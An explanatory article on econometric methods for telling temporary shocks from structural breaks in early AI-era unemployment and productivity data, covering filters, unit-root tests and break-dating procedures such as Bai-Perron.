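# Telling temporary shocks from structural breaks in early AI-era economic data

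## What is the difference between a temporary shock and a structural break?

Economists sort changes in a series, such as the unemployment rate or output per hour worked, by how long they last. A temporary shock is a disturbance whose effect on the series dies out within months or over a business cycle, such as a hurricane that shuts factories for two weeks. A structural break is a lasting change in the series' level, growth rate or relationship to other series, such as the slowdown in US productivity growth that began around 1973 and lasted about two decades.

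A temporary shock and a structural break can look the same in their first months, which makes early AI-era economic data hard to interpret. US unemployment began drifting up in the second half of 2023, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Lower interest rates can help if weak demand explains slow hiring, but they will not bring the old jobs back if firms permanently need fewer people. In *AI Paradox*, a Bank of Canada staff paper, Brault, Yang and Haghighi (2026) warn that rising youth unemployment could come from either source, and that a central bank needs to know which before it sets policy.

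### Trend, cycle and noise

Write $y_t$ for the value of a series in month $t$. The usual decomposition is

$$y_t = \tau_t + c_t + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\tau_t$ is the trend (the lasting part), $c_t$ is the cycle (the part that returns to zero) and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise, mostly survey error and one-off events such as a strike. Statistical agencies publish only the sum. Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell, pioneers in dating American recessions, declined in 1946 to define cycles as departures from a normal state. Cerra, Fatás and Saxena, in *Hysteresis and Business Cycles*, quote their reason: "we cannot observe normal states of trade". Statistical filters will estimate the split, but they do worst on the newest months.

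Five patterns matter for what follows:

- A blip moves the noise. The series jumps for one month and is back the next.
- A business-cycle dip moves the cycle. It can take quarters to build and years to fade, while the trend stays where it was.
- A level shift moves the trend once, and the series then fluctuates around its new level.
- A growth shift changes the slope of the trend. If output per hour used to grow 1.5 percent a year and now grows 2.5 percent, it stands only 1 percent above the old path after one year, but 10 percent above it after ten.
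- A changed relationship alters the link between two series, each of which may look ordinary by itself. Unemployment and job vacancies normally move in opposite directions along what economists call the Beveridge curve. During the pandemic the whole curve moved outward, as Michaillat and Saez (2024), in *Has the Recession Started?*, note, so that a given unemployment rate went with more vacancies than before.

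Level shifts, growth shifts and changed relationships are all structural breaks, and one model covers them. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, writes it as a regression whose coefficients change at a break date $T_1$:

$$y_t = \beta_1 x_t + e_t \quad (t \le T_1), \qquad y_t = \beta_2 x_t + e_t \quad (t > T_1)$$

If $x_t$ is a constant, $\beta$ is the average level of the series and the break is a level shift. If $x_t$ counts the months, $\beta$ is the slope of the trend. If $x_t$ is another series, such as the vacancy rate, $\beta$ measures the relationship between the two series. In a partial break, some coefficients change and the others stay the same.

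### One rise and three continuations

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' unemployment rate is the percentage of the labor force that is unemployed. The labor force consists of people with jobs plus people without one who are available and have looked for work in the past four weeks. Suppose the rate has been steady at 4.0 percent and then climbs to 4.5 percent over six months. Here are three things that could happen next.

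| Month | Full recovery | Permanent plateau | Continued rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| 12 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

In month 6, an analyst has the same numbers in every column, so no calculation on those numbers alone can tell the columns apart. A method that favors one column is also using information about earlier episodes or other series.

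Even at month 18, the data can be read in more than one way. The plateau might come before a recovery that is slow to start, and the continued rise might be the first half of a recession. The unemployment rate is a share of the labor force and cannot climb forever, so the continued rise must eventually turn into a recovery or a plateau at a higher rate.

Unemployment has just followed a pattern close to the one in the first column. It rose from 4.1 percent in June 2025 to 4.5 percent that November. By November 2026 it was back down to 4.0 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Anyone who declared a permanent rise in late 2025 from that series alone was wrong about that series.

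It is less clear whether the job market recovered along with the unemployment rate. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, writes that the rate's November decline came for the "wrong reasons" because people had left the labor force. The participation rate, the share of adults in the labor force, did fall over the year from 62.5 to 61.8 percent. But the Bureau's annual update to its population estimates by itself lowered measured participation by 0.4 points in 2026. The remaining fall of about 0.3 points is small enough to be sampling error.

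### Sampling error

The unemployment rate comes from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households, so it would vary a little even if nothing in the economy changed. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that arises because a sample differs by chance from the population. A 90 percent confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors. If one repeated the survey many times, 90 percent of such intervals would contain the true value. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Understanding Standard Errors (SEs) and Confidence Intervals* gives the example of the unemployment rate of college graduates, where an estimate of 2.8 percent with a standard error of 0.13 percentage points has an interval of 2.59 to 3.01 percent.

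The Bureau also publishes the smallest change over time that is statistically significant at that level. In October 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Statistical summary table* (2026) put it at 0.21 points over one month, 0.25 over three and 0.27 over six. The half-point rise in the example therefore has a confidence interval of roughly 0.23 to 0.77 points, so chance in which households were surveyed is a poor explanation for it. Neither the interval nor a larger survey would show how long the rise will last.

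Power is the probability that a test detects a change of a given size when the change is real. It is easy to forget because a test gives no sign when it misses a real change. The Bureau's thresholds imply that the one-month test would detect a true 0.1-point rise in unemployment about one time in five. The six-month test would detect a true 0.5-point rise about 92 percent of the time. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power, which here would require a true six-month rise of about 0.4 points.

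Recent unemployment data show how tests with low power can miss real changes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Why a +0.1 percentage point over-the-month difference in the unemployment rate* counts only two significant monthly changes in the national rate between January 2024 and March 2026. At 90 percent confidence, chance alone would produce two or three in that many months. Yet unemployment was rising for much of the period. The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding Statistical Significance in Monthly Unemployment Data* (2026) uses three-month changes instead and finds significant increases in October 2023, June and July 2024, and September 2025.

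### Persistence and hysteresis

A change can last for years and still be temporary in the sense that matters here. Suppose that each month the cycle keeps a fraction $\rho$ of its previous value:

$$c_t = \rho\, c_{t-1} + e_t$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, half of a shock is gone in under seven months. With $\rho = 0.98$, that takes almost three years. With $\rho = 1$, the shock never fades, and what looked like a cycle is part of the trend. If unemployment rises by half a point, 0.44 points of the rise remain after six months with $\rho = 0.98$, and all 0.50 remain with $\rho = 1$. The survey is not precise enough to detect that 0.06-point difference, even though the first rise is temporary and the second is permanent.

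Even long data series can fail to show whether shocks are temporary or permanent. In 1982, Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser tested 14 long US series, and for all but unemployment they could not reject the hypothesis that shocks are permanent. Cerra and colleagues point out that the tests had low power, so they could not reject a slow recovery toward a stable trend either.

A temporary slump can cause permanent damage, a process called hysteresis. People who are out of work for a long time lose skills and contacts, and some stop looking for jobs. Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Summers brought the term into the study of business cycles in 1986 to explain why European unemployment stayed high. Under hysteresis, part of the effect remains after the cause goes away, so a single episode involves both a temporary shock and a level shift and cannot be classified as only one of them.

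Economists disagree about how much of this happens. Yagan (2019), in *Employment Hysteresis from the Great Recession*, compared US local areas and found that a 1-percentage-point larger unemployment shock in 2007–9 still lowered the share of working-age people with jobs by over 0.3 points in 2015. *Hysteresis in Employment among Disadvantaged Workers*, which follows less-educated men across states, finds substantial effects that are essentially gone within three years. The populations and methods differ, so the results need not conflict, but only the first looks like permanent damage. For the whole economy, Furlanetto, Lepetit and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Hysteresis Effects*, attribute more than half of the fluctuations in long-run US output growth to demand shocks with permanent effects. Economists who disagree reply that growth was already slowing before 2008 and that the boom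 hid the slowdown.

Whether a change looks temporary or structural can depend on which data series is used. Furlanetto and colleagues note that after the 2008 recession, the unemployment rate eventually returned to its old level, but the share of the population with a job did not. Someone who looked only at unemployment would have concluded that the shock was temporary.

A permanent change in the economy can also have a temporary effect. Brault and colleagues report a common expectation that AI will raise unemployment while displaced workers find new jobs, but then leave the natural rate of unemployment (the rate that remains once the business cycle is removed) unchanged or lower. On that view, AI could change production permanently but raise unemployment only temporarily.

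### Whether a change lasts and whether AI caused it

People often confuse whether a change is permanent with whether AI caused it. Brault and colleagues, for example, classify weak labor markets as the result of either insufficient demand or technology-induced reallocation, which leaves out lasting changes with other causes. An aging population or lower immigration can hold down job growth for decades, even without AI. AI can also have temporary effects. US manufacturing has added 117,000 jobs since December 2025, and Rainey credits AI investment with supporting the sector's latest gains. Some of the demand from that investment may end once the data centers are built.

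A long enough run of one series can establish that its level has shifted, but not what caused the break, especially when interest rates and much else were changing around the time of ChatGPT's release. Identifying the cause requires comparisons, most of which use AI exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is being used to do. One estimate cited by Brault and colleagues is that about 80 percent of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent have at least half. A high score does not mean that the job will disappear, since AI may help the worker instead of replacing them.

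The job-finding rate is the share of unemployed people who find work in a given month. Unemployment can rise because more people lose jobs or because the unemployed take longer to find new ones, and the job-finding rate measures only the second cause. Brault and colleagues would read high job-finding in growing occupations, together with more separations in AI-exposed ones, as a sign of structural change. They also claim that separations fall in an ordinary downturn, which is doubtful because quits fall but layoffs rise.

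Labor productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output relative to labor and capital inputs taken together. In growth rates the two are linked:

labor productivity growth = TFP growth + capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour

With a capital share of one third, giving workers 3 percent more equipment per hour worked raises labor productivity by about 1 percent even if TFP does not change. Heavy spending on servers can therefore raise output per hour before anyone has learned to use AI well.

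### False alarms and late detection

Anyone watching for a break can report one that never occurred (a false alarm) or detect a real one only after a long delay (late detection). Waiting for more data makes false alarms less likely but delays detection. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011), a survey of the statistical theory, treats this trade-off as the essence of the problem.

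The Sahm rule, a recession indicator, detects a recent rise in unemployment but not whether the rise is permanent. It takes the average unemployment rate of the latest three months, subtracts the lowest such average of the past year, and signals a recession when the gap reaches 0.5 points. In the six-month example, the gap is only 0.4 points in month 6. If unemployment then keeps rising, the rule signals a recession in month 7. It does so in month 8 on the plateau and never in the recovery. On the plateau, the gap is back at zero by month 20, even though unemployment has not fallen.

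A lower threshold would detect recessions sooner, but it would also have produced a false alarm in June 2003, when the gap reached 0.5 points without a recession. Michaillat and Saez partly solved this problem by requiring vacancies to fall as well as unemployment to rise. This removed enough noise to lower the threshold to 0.3 points and cut the average delay from 2.1 months to 0.8. The new rule produced no errors on data since 1929. In August 2024 it put the probability of a recession at 48 percent. *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (Michaillat, 2025) now classifies that slowdown as not a recession, although many detection rules had signaled one.

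The National Bureau of Economic Research committee that officially dates US recessions instead chooses to wait until it is unlikely to need a major revision. On average, it has announced a recession 6.3 months after the start, and in 2008 it took 11 months.

Theory puts a price on caution. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) derives a lower bound on the delay of any method, which grows with

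$$\frac{1}{K}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is the false-alarm probability one will accept and $K$ measures how different the data look before and after the change. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) likewise ties the trade-off to the distance between the two distributions. For independent monthly data with normal noise, a level shift of $d$ standard deviations gives $K = d^2$. Cutting the accepted risk of a false alarm from 10 percent to 1 percent then adds at least 2.3 months to the bound when the shift is as large as the typical monthly noise, 9 months when it is half as large, and 37 months when it is a quarter as large. An effect of AI that builds up gradually would start at the small end of that range.

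## Can trend and cycle be separated in a single series?

Trend and cycle can be separated in a single series only with an added assumption, because any number of splits into trend, cycle and noise add up to the same published figures. Each method gets its split from an assumption about how the trend moves, for instance that it follows a straight line or takes a small random step every quarter. The split for the latest few quarters depends heavily on that assumption.

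### Unit roots

Here are two descriptions of real GDP, in logarithms so that a step of 0.01 is about 1 percent:

$$y_t = a + g\,t + c_t \qquad \text{or} \qquad y_t = y_{t-1} + g + e_t$$

In the first series, the trend is a fixed line and the cycle $c_t$ fades, so GDP grows unusually fast after a recession until it is back on the line. Economists call such a series trend-stationary. In the second, GDP grows by $g$ from its current level, so a 3 percent drop leaves it permanently 3 percent lower than it would have been. This series has a unit root, meaning that the coefficient on its previous value is exactly one, as in the $\rho = 1$ case above.

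A series with a unit root can also have a temporary part. *A Unit Root in Postwar U.S. Real GDP Still Cannot Be Rejected* (Cushman, 2016) defines a unit root to mean that at least a portion of each shock is permanent. That portion can exceed 100 percent. *Unit Roots, Structural Breaks and Trends* (Stock, 1994) cites a 1948 finding that many annual series fit a rule in which 0.3 of one year's change carries over into the next. Under this rule, a 1-point drop leads to further drops of 0.3, 0.09 and so on, and the series ends up 1.43 points lower.

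The results mentioned above, from Nelson and Plosser's *Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series* (1982), made the unit root the default view. The paper used the Dickey-Fuller test, which takes a unit root as its null hypothesis and rejects it only on strong evidence. With 100 observations and $\rho = 0.9$, Stock puts the test's power at 0.19. If those observations are quarterly, half of every shock fades within seven quarters, yet an economist with 25 years of data would fail to reject the unit root about four times out of five. Only about 16 quarters have passed since ChatGPT's release. Monthly data would triple the number of observations but barely help, because less of a shock fades in a month than in a quarter.

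Economists have kept testing GDP anyway. Cushman counts 33 published results for the postwar US, 12 of which reject the unit root. Some rejections will occur by chance, since ten independent tests at the 5 percent level would produce at least one false rejection 40 percent of the time. After correcting for this and for individual tests' tendency to reject too often, he cannot reject a unit root over 1947–2007. He concedes that the tests' low power may be the reason.

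Christiano and Eichenbaum (1989), in *Unit Roots in Real GNP*, ask whether economists know if real GNP has a unit root and whether they should care, and answer "No, and maybe not." Rudebusch (1992), in *Trends and Random Walks in Macroeconomic Time Series*, gives a reason to care: for many series, trend-stationary and difference-stationary models imply very different persistence, even though tests cannot choose between them. McCallum (1993), in *Unit Roots in Macroeconomic Time Series*, thinks the useful question is how large the permanent part is relative to the temporary part, and finds that this cannot be estimated accurately from existing data.

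The disagreement became practical in 2009, when Greg Mankiw cited the likely unit root in GDP to doubt the Obama administration's forecast of a strong recovery. Brad DeLong and Paul Krugman replied that the shocks behind that recession were temporary. GDP did not return to its earlier trend, but earlier recessions gave evidence for both sides. Cushman finds that GDP more or less regained its old trend after the recessions of 1969–70, 1980 and 1981–82, but not after those of 1973–75, 1990–91 and 2007–09. The 2001 case is ambiguous.

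### Perron's single break

Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, showed that a single break can be mistaken for a unit root. Suppose GDP has only brief fluctuations around a straight trend line, but the line once dropped by 10 percent. The standard test fits a single unbroken line to the whole series. GDP then stays on one side of the fitted line for years at a time, much as it would if shocks never faded. Perron proved that the standard tests fail to reject the unit root even in an unlimited sample.

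He then repeated the tests, allowing for one break. He could reject the unit root for 11 of Nelson and Plosser's 14 series by allowing a drop in level at the crash of 1929, and for postwar output by allowing a change in slope at the 1973 oil shock. On his account, only those two shocks had lasting effects.

Zivot and Andrews, in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, objected that Perron took the break dates as given. Someone who picks a break date after looking at the data has in effect tried many dates, and should demand stronger evidence. In Cushman's list, Perron's test rejects a unit root in output over 1947–1986, but Zivot and Andrews' test does not.

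For a short run of data, the two views differ on how often permanent shocks occur. Suppose employment has fallen 1 percent below its old path since 2022. If employment has a unit root, some of that gap is probably permanent, whatever caused it. If Perron is right, the gap will close unless something on the scale of 1929 or 1973 has happened. Four years of data are too few to establish how rare such events are, so an analyst's judgment about the gap depends heavily on prior beliefs.

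### Beveridge-Nelson, Hodrick-Prescott and Hamilton

Stephen Beveridge and Charles Nelson proposed in 1981 that the trend is where one would forecast the series to settle in the distant future, leaving out normal growth. If a fraction $\phi$ of each unusual change carries over into the next period, this gives

$$\tau_t = y_t + \frac{\phi}{1-\phi}\,(\Delta y_t - g)$$

where $\Delta y_t$ is the latest change in the series. With $\phi = 0.3$, growth 1 point below normal lowers the estimated trend by 1.43 points. GDP falls by only 1 point, so it ends a bad year 0.43 points *above* trend, which is hardly what most people mean by a recession. The method also needs a good forecast for the distant future, and a model with only a few lags can easily miss a recovery that takes many years.

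The Hodrick-Prescott filter, which is far more widely used, looks for a smooth trend that stays close to the data. It chooses the values of $\tau_t$ that minimize

$$\sum_t (y_t-\tau_t)^2 + \lambda \sum_t \left[(\tau_t-\tau_{t-1})-(\tau_{t-1}-\tau_{t-2})\right]^2$$

The first sum penalizes distance from the data and the second penalizes changes in the trend's slope. If $\lambda$ is zero, the trend equals the data, and as $\lambda$ grows, the trend approaches a straight line. Robert Hodrick and Edward Prescott set $\lambda$ to 1600 for quarterly data. They believed a large quarterly change would be about 5 percent in the cycle and one-eighth of a percent in the trend, and $(5 / 0.125)^2 = 1600$.

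Hamilton (2018), in *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter*, argues that the filter creates cycles that are not in the data. He applies it to series that are close to random walks, such as stock prices, and gets smooth, predictable swings. He also estimates $\lambda$ from the data instead of assuming it, and typically gets a value around 1, at which the trend would hardly differ from the series.

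Hamilton's third complaint, the most relevant to recent data, is that the filter uses later observations to estimate the trend at earlier dates. In a chart drawn today, the 2008 stock-market crash is a dip below a flat trend, because the filter also uses data from the rebound. He reran the filter using only the data available at each date and found that, in early 2009, it would have treated much of the crash as permanent.

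Hamilton suggests instead using a regression to predict the series eight quarters ahead from its four latest values, and treating the prediction error as the cycle. For a random walk, this comes close to taking the change over two years, $y_t - y_{t-8}$. The rule is simple and uses no future data, but if the series shifts permanently by 1 point, the whole point counts as cycle for eight quarters and then moves into the trend. The method would therefore label any permanent AI effect temporary for its first two years, regardless of the data. Moura, in a comment on *Why you should never use the Hodrick-Prescott filter*, also objects that Hamilton's trend lags the data by construction. He adds that the two-year horizon is about as arbitrary as $\lambda$, and that this filter introduces its own patterns.

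The methods agree better on the timing of the output gap, the difference between actual output and its trend, than on its size. *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (2025) compares its own estimates with those from several single-series filters, including the Hodrick-Prescott and Hamilton filters, and finds that the peaks and troughs line up. The size of the gap is much harder to estimate. *Monitoring the Economy in Real Time* (2022) fits two models to the same US data. The first, whose trend is estimated freely, attributes most of the slowdown since 2008 to the trend. The second uses the Congressional Budget Office's estimates of potential output and shows the economy below potential most of the time.

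### The Kalman updating rule

Unobserved-components models state openly how trend and cycle move, and estimate both. The Hodrick-Prescott filter is a special case in which the cycle is pure noise and the researcher fixes the ratio of the variances. Ahn and Carollo's estimate of the natural rate of unemployment also rests on a split into trend and cycle. The simplest model has only a trend that takes random steps and noise around it:

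$$y_t = \tau_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \tau_t = \tau_{t-1} + \eta_t$$

Let $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ be the variance of the noise and $\sigma_\eta^2$ the variance of the trend's steps. Before the new figure arrives, the best guess for it is the old trend estimate, $\hat\tau_{t-1}$. The surprise is $y_t - \hat\tau_{t-1}$. Part of it is error in that guess about the trend, with variance $M$, and the rest is noise. The best estimate credits the trend with its share of the total variance:

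$$\hat\tau_t = \hat\tau_{t-1} + K\,(y_t - \hat\tau_{t-1}), \qquad K = \frac{M}{M+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

This is the Kalman filter's updating rule: new estimate = old estimate + $K$ × surprise. After the update, the remaining error variance is $K\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. The trend then takes another step, which adds $\sigma_\eta^2$. Once the process settles down, $M = K\sigma_\varepsilon^2 + \sigma_\eta^2$, and substituting this into the formula for $K$ gives

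$$\frac{K^2}{1-K} = \frac{\sigma_\eta^2}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

So $K$ depends only on the ratio of trend variance to noise variance. When the noise is large and the trend rarely moves much, $K$ is small and the estimate changes slowly.

Suppose the trend shifts once and stays at its new value. Each quarterly update closes a fraction $K$ of the remaining gap between the estimated trend and the true one, so after $n$ quarters the estimate reflects, on average, a share $1-(1-K)^n$ of the shift.

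| K per quarter | Noise variance ÷ trend variance | Quarters to recognize half | Quarters to recognize 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 380 | 14 | 45 |
| 0.10 | 90 | 7 | 22 |
| 0.20 | 20 | 4 | 11 |
| 0.40 | 3.75 | 2 | 5 |

If $y_t$ is productivity growth, a shift in its trend is a growth shift. With $K = 0.1$, if trend growth rises from 1.5 to 2.5 percent a year, the estimate averages 1.84 percent after one year and 2.31 percent after four, and takes five and a half years to reach 2.4 percent. A larger $K$ would be faster, but a single unusual quarter moves the estimated trend four times as far with $K = 0.4$ as with $K = 0.1$. Economists have fitted this updating rule to published productivity forecasts.

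The slow response is appropriate if the trend takes small steps every quarter, but it works poorly after one large break, which is almost impossible under the model's assumptions. After such a break, the model's forecasts keep missing in the same direction. If the model were correct, its errors would be unrelated to one another, so a long run of errors in one direction is evidence against it.

### The end-of-sample problem

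A filter can use data from both before and after a date in the middle of a long series, but for the latest quarter it has no later data. In the simple model with $K = 0.1$, the error variance of the newest trend estimate is therefore 1.9 times that of a mid-sample estimate, even when the model is exactly right.

Real models are not exactly right, and their errors are larger. Orphanides and van Norden (2002), in *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time*, measured these errors in output-gap estimates for the US. They applied eight methods to the GDP figures as published in each quarter from 1966 to 1997 and kept each method's estimate for the latest quarter. They then compared these estimates with what the same methods gave on the data published in early 2000.

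| Method | Typical size of final gap (points) | Typical revision (points) | Real-time gap had the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.87 | 5.12 | 49% |
| Straight line with a 1973 break | 2.58 | 1.78 | 22% |
| Quadratic curve | 2.72 | 2.91 | 35% |
| Hodrick-Prescott | 1.65 | 1.83 | 41% |
| Watson: constant trend growth, plus cycle | 2.37 | 2.78 | 42% |
| Kuttner: Watson plus inflation | 3.63 | 3.97 | 49% |
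| Harvey-Clark: drifting trend growth, plus cycle | 2.17 | 1.82 | 34% |
| Gerlach-Smets: Harvey-Clark plus inflation | 1.95 | 2.17 | 41% |

For six of the eight methods, the root mean square of the revisions was larger than the standard deviation of the gap itself. The revisions were also persistent. With the Hodrick-Prescott filter, 93 percent of one quarter's error carried over into the next, a half-life of more than two years. Around business-cycle peaks, that filter underestimated the gap by 2.4 points on average, so a booming economy looked close to normal.

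The 1970s show how a shift in growth can distort these estimates. At the bottom of the 1975 recession, a straight-line trend put output more than 10 percent below normal. On the 2000 data, the same method put it roughly at normal. The early trend line extrapolated the fast growth of the postwar decades, so what later looked like slower trend growth first looked like an enormous slump. The version with a 1973 break gave the wrong sign least often, but Orphanides and van Norden supplied the break date themselves, although they applied it only from 1977, when they judged that an economist could reasonably have known about it.

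Better data would not have made early estimates of the output gap much more reliable. With the Hodrick-Prescott filter, revisions to published GDP typically changed the estimated gap by 0.66 points, while the arrival of later quarters changed it by 1.60. Even with hindsight, estimates from the two models with drifting trend growth were so uncertain that the 95 percent confidence interval around the final gap included zero in virtually every quarter.

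Economists have since tried to ease the problem by adding forecasts to the end of a series before filtering it, or by using other indicators such as factories' capacity use. The Federal Reserve's staff also use judgment, and Edge and Rudd reported in 2016 that the staff's real-time gaps had become more reliable since the mid-1990s. But *The Federal Reserve's output gap* finds a much smaller improvement once the final estimates include the revisions that followed the global financial crisis. The staff no longer systematically put the gap too low, as they did in the 1980s, but their revisions are still as large as the gap.

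### Adding a second series

A second series can help, but it has to carry information about the trend. In the table, both models with inflation have larger revisions than the same models without it, although inflation seemed a good candidate because prices tend to rise faster when output is above trend. Orphanides and van Norden attribute the larger revisions to the extra coefficients, which are hard to estimate in real time.

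Using consumption to separate trend from cycle has worked better. If households spend according to the income they expect in the long run, a fall in GDP without a fall in consumption is probably temporary. Cushman used a model built on this idea to forecast GDP after seven postwar recessions. Its typical error was 1.4 percent, against 2.8 percent for a model that always returns GDP to a straight line and 2.5 percent for one that treats every shock as permanent. He used revised data, so a forecaster at the time would have done somewhat worse. The method also depends on households recognizing lasting changes in their incomes early, which is a strong assumption for AI because even economists dispute its effects.

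## How do statistical tests find and date a break?

To find a break, an economist fits one model to the whole series and another whose coefficients change at some date, then checks whether the second model fits better by more than chance would explain. The date that gives the best fit is the estimated break date. This method works well for a large break in the middle of a long series, but badly for a modest break in the last four years, where any effect of AI would be.

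### A known date

Gregory Chow published the standard test for a date fixed in advance in 1960. Let SSE be the sum of squared errors, which adds up the squared gaps between the data and the fitted values. The Chow statistic is

$$F = \frac{(SSE_0 - SSE_1)/k}{SSE_1/(n-m)}$$

where $SSE_0$ comes from the model without a break and $SSE_1$ from the model with one. There are $n$ observations, $k$ coefficients that may change at the break, and $m$ coefficients in total in the model with a break.

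Suppose productivity grows at annual rates of 1, 2, 2, 1, 2, 3, 3 and 2 percent over eight quarters, and a new technology arrives after the fourth. A single average of 2 leaves squared errors of 4, while separate averages of 1.5 and 2.5 leave squared errors of 2. That gives

$$F = \frac{(4-2)/1}{2/(8-2)} = 6.0$$

If there were no break and the noise were independent and normal, $F$ would exceed 5.99 only 5 percent of the time. The test therefore narrowly rejects a constant average at the 5 percent level.

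When only the average changes, $F$ is the square of a simpler statistic:

$$t = \frac{\text{shift}}{\text{noise} \times \sqrt{1/n_1 + 1/n_2}}$$

The noise is the standard deviation of the errors, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of observations before and after the break. Here the shift is 1 point, the noise is 0.58 and $t$ is 2.45.

### An unknown date

A technology may take a while to affect productivity, so one might try other dates in the same eight quarters.

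| Break after quarter | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared errors left | 3.33 | 3.47 | 2.00 | 1.87 | 3.33 |
| F | 1.2 | 0.9 | 6.0 | 6.9 | 1.2 |

The best fit has the break after quarter 5. The usual 5 percent threshold of 5.99 is too low a bar for its $F$ of 6.9, because the search picked quarter 5 for its large $F$. Zivot and Andrews raised the same objection to Perron's dates. In a long series with no break, the largest statistic over the middle 70 percent of dates exceeds the usual 5 percent threshold about 40 percent of the time.

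In 1960 Richard Quandt suggested testing for a break at every date and using the largest statistic, but he had no threshold for it. The usual theory fails because a series without a break has no break date to estimate. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) worked out the distribution, and Andrews's 2003 correction, published under the same title, gives more accurate thresholds from 100,000 simulations. For one coefficient and a search over the middle 70 percent of the sample, the 5 percent threshold is 8.68, compared with 3.84 for a known date in a long sample. In terms of $t$, the threshold rises from 1.96 to 2.95. Eight quarters are far too few for these thresholds to be accurate, but a statistic of 6.9 would not reach 8.68.

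Even the higher thresholds can be too low in samples of realistic length. Hansen tested for a change in seven coefficients of a forecasting equation for US GDP growth, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The largest statistic was 27, just above the 1 percent threshold of 26.72, and the theoretical p-value was 0.008. He then simulated many series without a break, keeping the actual predictors and giving each quarter noise on the scale of its actual error. About 11 percent of them produced a statistic at least that large, so the apparent break was no longer significant. A break in the volatility of GDP growth, which he dated to 1983, remained clearly significant under the same check.

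### The Bai-Perron procedure

A long series may contain several breaks. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the usual procedure for finding them, which has four steps:

1. Choose a minimum segment length, so that no segment's average rests on a handful of observations. With monthly data this might be 10 or 12 months.
2. For each possible number of breaks, find the set of dates that leaves the smallest sum of squared errors. With 200 quarters and five breaks there are about 2.5 billion sets before the minimum length rules some out. Bai and Perron (2003), in *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models*, avoid checking them one by one. There are only 20,100 possible segments, and their algorithm builds the best split with five breaks from the best splits with four.
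3. Choose the number of breaks. An extra break always improves the fit, so analysts often use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for each additional coefficient and date. For a series of averages, one more break must cut the squared errors by about 5 percent in 200 quarters, but by about 15 percent in 48 months.
4. Compute a confidence interval for each date.

An alternative to using the BIC is to test for a single break, split the sample there and test each part again. Hansen notes that a forecaster who needs only the latest break can test only the most recent part after each split. But each split leaves fewer observations for the next test.

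In *Introducing and Repealing an EV Subsidy*, Dunker and Garg (2026) applied the procedure to 132 months of vehicle registrations in New Zealand, with a minimum segment of 10 months. They found breaks for battery-electric cars in July 2017, June 2021, July 2022 and December 2023. Registrations also collapsed during the 2020 lockdown, but this temporary shock was too short to form a segment, so it did not count as a break for these cars.

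A temporary shock that lasted longer than the minimum segment would still register as a break. The procedure would report a three-year slump as one break when it began and another when it ended, and until the second break the slump would look the same as a permanent drop. A reported break is therefore not enough to show a lasting change in the economy.

The results can also depend on how one measures the series. When Dunker and Garg took logarithms, they found two more breaks for battery-electric cars, in March 2015 and May 2016. Their model assumes a constant average within each segment, so it can fit steady growth only as a series of steps, which probably explains the early breaks. If the effects of AI adoption built up gradually, they could produce similar steps, and the dates would depend mostly on the method.

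### Confidence intervals for the date

Bai's interval for the date of a shift in the average is

$$\hat T_1 \pm c\left(\frac{\text{noise}}{\text{shift}}\right)^2$$

with $c = 11$ for 95 percent confidence. If the shift is as large as the typical quarterly noise, the interval extends 11 quarters in each direction. If the shift is half as large, it extends 44 quarters, or 11 years. The length of the series does not appear in the formula, because only observations near the break carry much information about its date.

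Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller showed that Bai's intervals are too short when breaks are small or moderate, so they contain the true date less often than they should. Their own method is more reliable but can give very wide intervals. For the doubtful break in GDP growth, which Hansen dated to late 1980, Bai's 90 percent interval ran from 1979 to 1982. Elliott and Müller's ran from 1981 to 2011, the end of the data, and did not include the estimated date.

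Eo and Morley (2015), in *Likelihood-ratio-based confidence sets for the timing of structural breaks*, build a range of possible break dates by keeping every date that a likelihood-ratio test does not reject. In their simulations, this method gave the shortest ranges on average without missing the true date too often. Using consumption data alongside GDP narrowed the ranges further, just as it helped to separate trend from cycle. They found that long-run US growth fell in the early 1970s, as other economists had found, and fell abruptly again in the mid-1990s. The mid-1990s are better known for a productivity boom, and even a narrow range of dates can be wrong if the model behind it is wrong.

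### Why recent breaks are the hardest

The Quandt-Andrews test usually leaves out the first and last 15 percent of the sample as possible break dates, because near either end one of the two averages is calculated from so few observations that a single unusual quarter can produce a large statistic. In a sample of 200 quarters ending in autumn 2026, the search leaves out the last 30, from spring 2019 on, including all 16 since late 2022. If the analyst kept adding new data without dropping any old data, the search would first include ChatGPT's release at the end of 2030.

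An analyst could leave out only 5 percent of the sample at each end, which would bring late 2022 into the search and raise the threshold from 8.68 to 9.71. Starting the sample in 2000 would also barely bring late 2022 into the search. But neither choice adds any information about the period after 2022.

The table uses the formula for $t$ to give the size of shift, as a multiple of the quarterly noise, that produces $t = 1.96$ when the break date is known.

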